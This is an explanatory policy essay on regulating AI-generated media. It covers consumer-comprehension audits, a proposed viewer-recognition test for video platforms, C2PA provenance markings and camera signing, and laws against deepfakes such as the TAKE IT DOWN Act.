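The law professor Lauren Willis proposed the first of these in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015). An independent tester would question a random sample of a financial firm's customers about the costs, benefits and risks of what they were buying. The firm would pay for the test and choose how to pass it, by explaining the product better or by selling a simpler one. Willis compares this to pollution rules that cap a factory's emissions without specifying what kind of chimney it must use, in *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (2019). Firms that failed could be fined, or lose the right to enforce terms that their customers didn't understand.

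Willis distrusts prescribed notices partly because they work better in the laboratory than outside it. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018) cites an experiment in which a new mortgage form helped people tell a fixed interest rate from an adjustable one. The improvement disappeared when the experimenter made small talk while they read. Companies can also work around a prescribed procedure. When American banks had to get customers' agreement before charging overdraft fees on debit card payments, many banks got it by confusing or harassing them.

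Regulators already use similar tests in a few places. Before an American drug company can sell a medicine widely without a prescription, it must show in a trial that buyers understand the directions. American courts also tend to find a practice deceptive if it misleads roughly 10 per cent of consumers, though they have never clearly justified that figure. Willis and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start by tolerating confusion among 50 per cent of customers and lower that limit over time.

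Willis also has doubts about the idea. Teaching customers may cost more than steering them to a suitable product, and many people might prefer that a regulator control the product so they don't have to become experts.

### A recognition test for a platform

A regulator could similarly hold a video platform to a measured rate of recognition. In one possible design, an independent auditor makes 50 realistic videos with popular AI tools and records 50 genuine ones of similar scenes. All 100 show harmless subjects, such as street scenes and cooking advice, so the test doesn't spread false news. The auditor strips the markings from ten of the AI videos, as a forger might, and uploads all 100 from ordinary accounts without telling the platform.

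The auditor then recruits 3,000 adults at random from the platform's active users and tells them only that the study is about how people use social media. They scroll through their own feeds, where the auditor's software inserts one test video with whatever label the platform gave it. After they scroll past it, the software asks whether a camera recorded the whole video, AI made all or part of it, or they don't know. Each person answers only once, because the question reveals the purpose of the study.

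A thousand people see an AI video and a thousand see a genuine one. The remaining thousand see a genuine video in a feed from which the software has removed all AI labels. The platform passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least 50 per cent of people shown an AI video recognise it as AI-made.
- The share who mistake a genuine video for AI is at most 5 percentage points higher with labels than without.

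A platform that labelled everything would meet the first condition but fail the second. A threshold of 50 per cent is a demanding start, since only 49 per cent of viewers recognised the AI-generated advertisement with the best label in MediaScience's test. The regulator could raise the threshold each year.

If 430 of the thousand people recognise the AI videos, the platform scores 43 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more because the answers concern only 50 videos. The platform has failed. If the auditor's records show that it labelled only 20 of the 50 AI videos, it needs better detection. If they show that it labelled 45, it needs a clearer label. The large sample matters because two groups of 200, the size Willis and colleagues describe as typical in court cases, can differ by about 10 points by chance.

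The test transfers well because its score combines coverage, noticing and understanding, and because the auditor knows where each video came from. The sanctions transfer less well because viewers sign no contract for a particular video, so a court has no misunderstood term to strike out. A regulator would have to rely on fines or published results. The auditor would also have to check whether platforms were cheating by detecting its accounts, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. It would have to check, too, whether they had stopped recommending realistic videos from unknown accounts, which would raise their score but make eyewitness footage harder to find.

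### Markings that software can act on

Few small investors read a prospectus, but fund managers and analysts do. Machine-readable markings could similarly let software read disclosures on pictures and video on viewers' behalf. A platform that finds an AI marking on apparent disaster footage could send the footage to a fact-checker before recommending it. A newsroom could check every picture that readers send in. A search engine could show an image's origin beside it or let users filter out AI images. A browser could display a notice when a website does not.

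In a hypothetical case, a fake flood video would reach a million people, none of whom would realise it was fake without help. If a label alerts a fifth of them, 800,000 are still deceived. If the platform instead detects the marking and stops recommending the video, cutting its audience by 80 per cent, at most 200,000 people are deceived, even if none of them reads a label.

For this to work, the AI tool must add the marking, editing software must preserve or update it, and the platform must read it before compressing the file and keep it afterwards. If an AI tool, an editing program, a messaging service and a platform each preserve the marking 90 per cent of the time, it survives all four only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

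In its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the standards body behind Content Credentials, recommends combining signed metadata, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. Signed metadata can hold a detailed history but is easy to strip out. An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot but holds little data, and people can sometimes remove or fake it. A fingerprint is a number calculated from the picture itself. Software can use it to look up a lost record in a database, though the match is only probable.

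According to the European Commission, the code of practice commits AI providers that sign it to help with detection as well as marking. But the AI Act doesn't require platforms to check content for these marks. California will require large platforms to do so from January 2027, and China already does.

Software that acts on markings can also do harm. A platform that demoted every marked file would punish artists and leave unmarked forgeries alone. C2PA (2024), in an assessment of the harms its own standard might cause, warns that people may have no way to appeal when an automated system misreads markings. It suggests that platforms disclose how they use markings and allow appeals. Platforms should therefore use a marking as a reason to look more closely at apparent news, not as grounds for removal.

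### How a camera signs a picture

Content Credentials can also help to show that a photograph is genuine. The signature works in four steps:

1. The camera runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string.
2. It puts this string in a record with other details, such as the device and the time.
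3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and calculate the string again from the image. If both checks succeed, nobody has altered the image or the record since the camera signed them.

A checking tool marks a credential "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. The second check matters because a forger can sign a fake with their own key and produce a valid record.

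Even a trusted credential proves only who signed the record and that it is intact. C2PA states that credentials don't establish whether the information in them is true, so a staged or falsely captioned photograph can carry one. The standard also doesn't prevent someone from removing the record completely, so a missing credential doesn't show that anyone tampered with the picture.

A camera can also sign a photograph of a screen that is showing a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. Apple instead offers Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that it announced in September 2026. According to Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it. If the user wants a viewable copy,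 Apple's servers check that signature, process the picture and add Apple's own signature. Apple's signature is the same on every such picture, so it doesn't identify the photographer. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that developers also raised this weakness.

### Who can sign in 2026

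Support for the C2PA standard has grown but remains patchy. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. C2PA (2026) also claims that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have "live applications" of the standard, but this is a much looser measure because companies can use the standard without certification.

Leica and Nikon began adding support for Content Credentials to their cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Phones matter more because far more people carry them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials only to photos edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10 adds them to every photo taken with its camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025).

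Video is less well supported than still images. In July 2025, Sony announced a camcorder that supports the standard, but the company's verification service for individual photographers still covers only still images. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that these photographers must buy a licence. LinkedIn and YouTube display Content Credentials, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026.

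C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", which is reasonable for a newsroom with time to investigate but hard on people who can't sign their pictures. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2021) argued that signing must stay optional and not become a condition of being trusted or visible online. C2PA's own assessment lists people who could lose out, including those with older devices, little money or a language the tools don't support. Some activists may also avoid signing because they fear the record will expose them.

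The problem gets worse as signing spreads. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 pictures are genuine, 250 are AI-made, and no AI-made picture carries a trusted camera signature. If cameras sign 10 per cent of the genuine pictures, 675 remain unsigned, and 73 per cent of unsigned pictures are genuine (675 of 925). If they sign 90 per cent, only 75 remain unsigned, and the share falls to 23 per cent (75 of 325). Viewers would then be right to doubt unsigned pictures, and a witness who couldn't sign would find it much harder to be believed. Platforms could reduce the harm by treating a signature as evidence that a picture is genuine without demoting pictures that lack one, and news organisations could keep verifying unsigned footage by other means.

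### From broker notices to a ban

Sometimes regulators give up on information altogether. When the Federal Reserve couldn't find an explanation of double-cycle billing that credit card customers understood, it banned the practice, as Willis and colleagues recount. (Under double-cycle billing, a late payment triggered extra interest retroactively.)

Regulation of mortgage brokers' pay followed a similar course. In January 2008 the Federal Reserve proposed that lenders could pay a broker only if the broker had first given the borrower a notice. The notice had to state the broker's total pay, explain that the borrower would bear the whole cost even if the lender paid the broker, and warn that such payments could influence the broker's advice.

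Macro International's *Consumer Testing of Mortgage Broker Disclosures* (2008) describes 35 interviews with recent borrowers over four rounds. The researchers revised the disclosure notice after each round. Borrowers learned how much the broker would earn, and later versions convinced more of them to shop around. But most never understood why a lender's payment gave the broker a reason to offer a higher interest rate. Many had assumed that brokers worked in the borrower's interest, and some thought that lenders set rates based only on creditworthiness.

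The notice also turned some people against brokers, as it had in the FTC's 2004 experiment. The researchers added a sentence explaining that lenders' own loan officers had the same conflict of interest, but some participants still believed they would pay less commission by going directly to a lender. Too few people were interviewed to tell how common each mistake was, but participants still made the mistakes after the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the notice.

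The Federal Reserve dropped the proposed notice in July 2008. In 2010 it adopted a rule, effective April 2011, that stopped lenders from paying brokers more for arranging a loan with a higher interest rate or other costlier terms. The rule also covered loan officers, whereas the notice had singled out brokers. Borrowers no longer had to understand the payment to be protected from it, though they still had to shop around to find a cheap loan.

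### Bans and removal duties for deepfakes

The broker rule worked on a practice that regulators could define precisely and find in company records. Deepfakes vary much more, and the case for banning them is stronger for some than for others.

| Conduct | What makes it harmful | Would an accurate AI label remove the harm? | Main difficulty with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The person did not consent | No | Removing copies quickly without removing lawful material |
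| Cloned voice used to ask for money | The listener pays the wrong person | Largely, but a fraudster won't add one | Finding the fraudster |
| Fake speech by a politician | Voters believe the politician said it | Partly | Protecting satire and political argument |

Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for a direct rule, because they humiliate the person shown even if every viewer knows they are fake. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish them without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Software can recognise these copies by their digital fingerprints, without anyone having to look at the image again.

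Fraud was illegal long before AI, so banning AI fraud adds little unless the ban makes offenders easier to catch or applies to the companies that carry their messages. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. The telephone company was a more dependable target because it was easy to locate and had a business to protect.

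Impersonation is harder to define. A ban on pretending to be someone to get money or information can leave parody alone, but a ban on deceptive political deepfakes has to separate parody from lies. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes because it probably violated the right to free speech. The law allowed labeled parodies, but it required lettering so large that the label would have filled the screen on the video at issue. Compulsory labels can therefore restrict speech, as bans can.

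Removal duties can lead platforms to take down lawful images. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious platform will remove almost anything reported. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people could use false reports to censor lawful material. A right of appeal and penalties for knowingly false reports would reduce that risk without making victims wait longer.

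Direct rules also cost more per case than labels. Someone has to investigate each fraud, and platforms need staff or software to handle reports at all hours, which is hardest for small platforms. Victims of sexual deepfakes must still find the images and report them, often on several sites. These burdens are easier to justify for sexual deepfakes and fraud, because a label would not lessen the injury to a deepfake's victim and a fraudster would not apply one.
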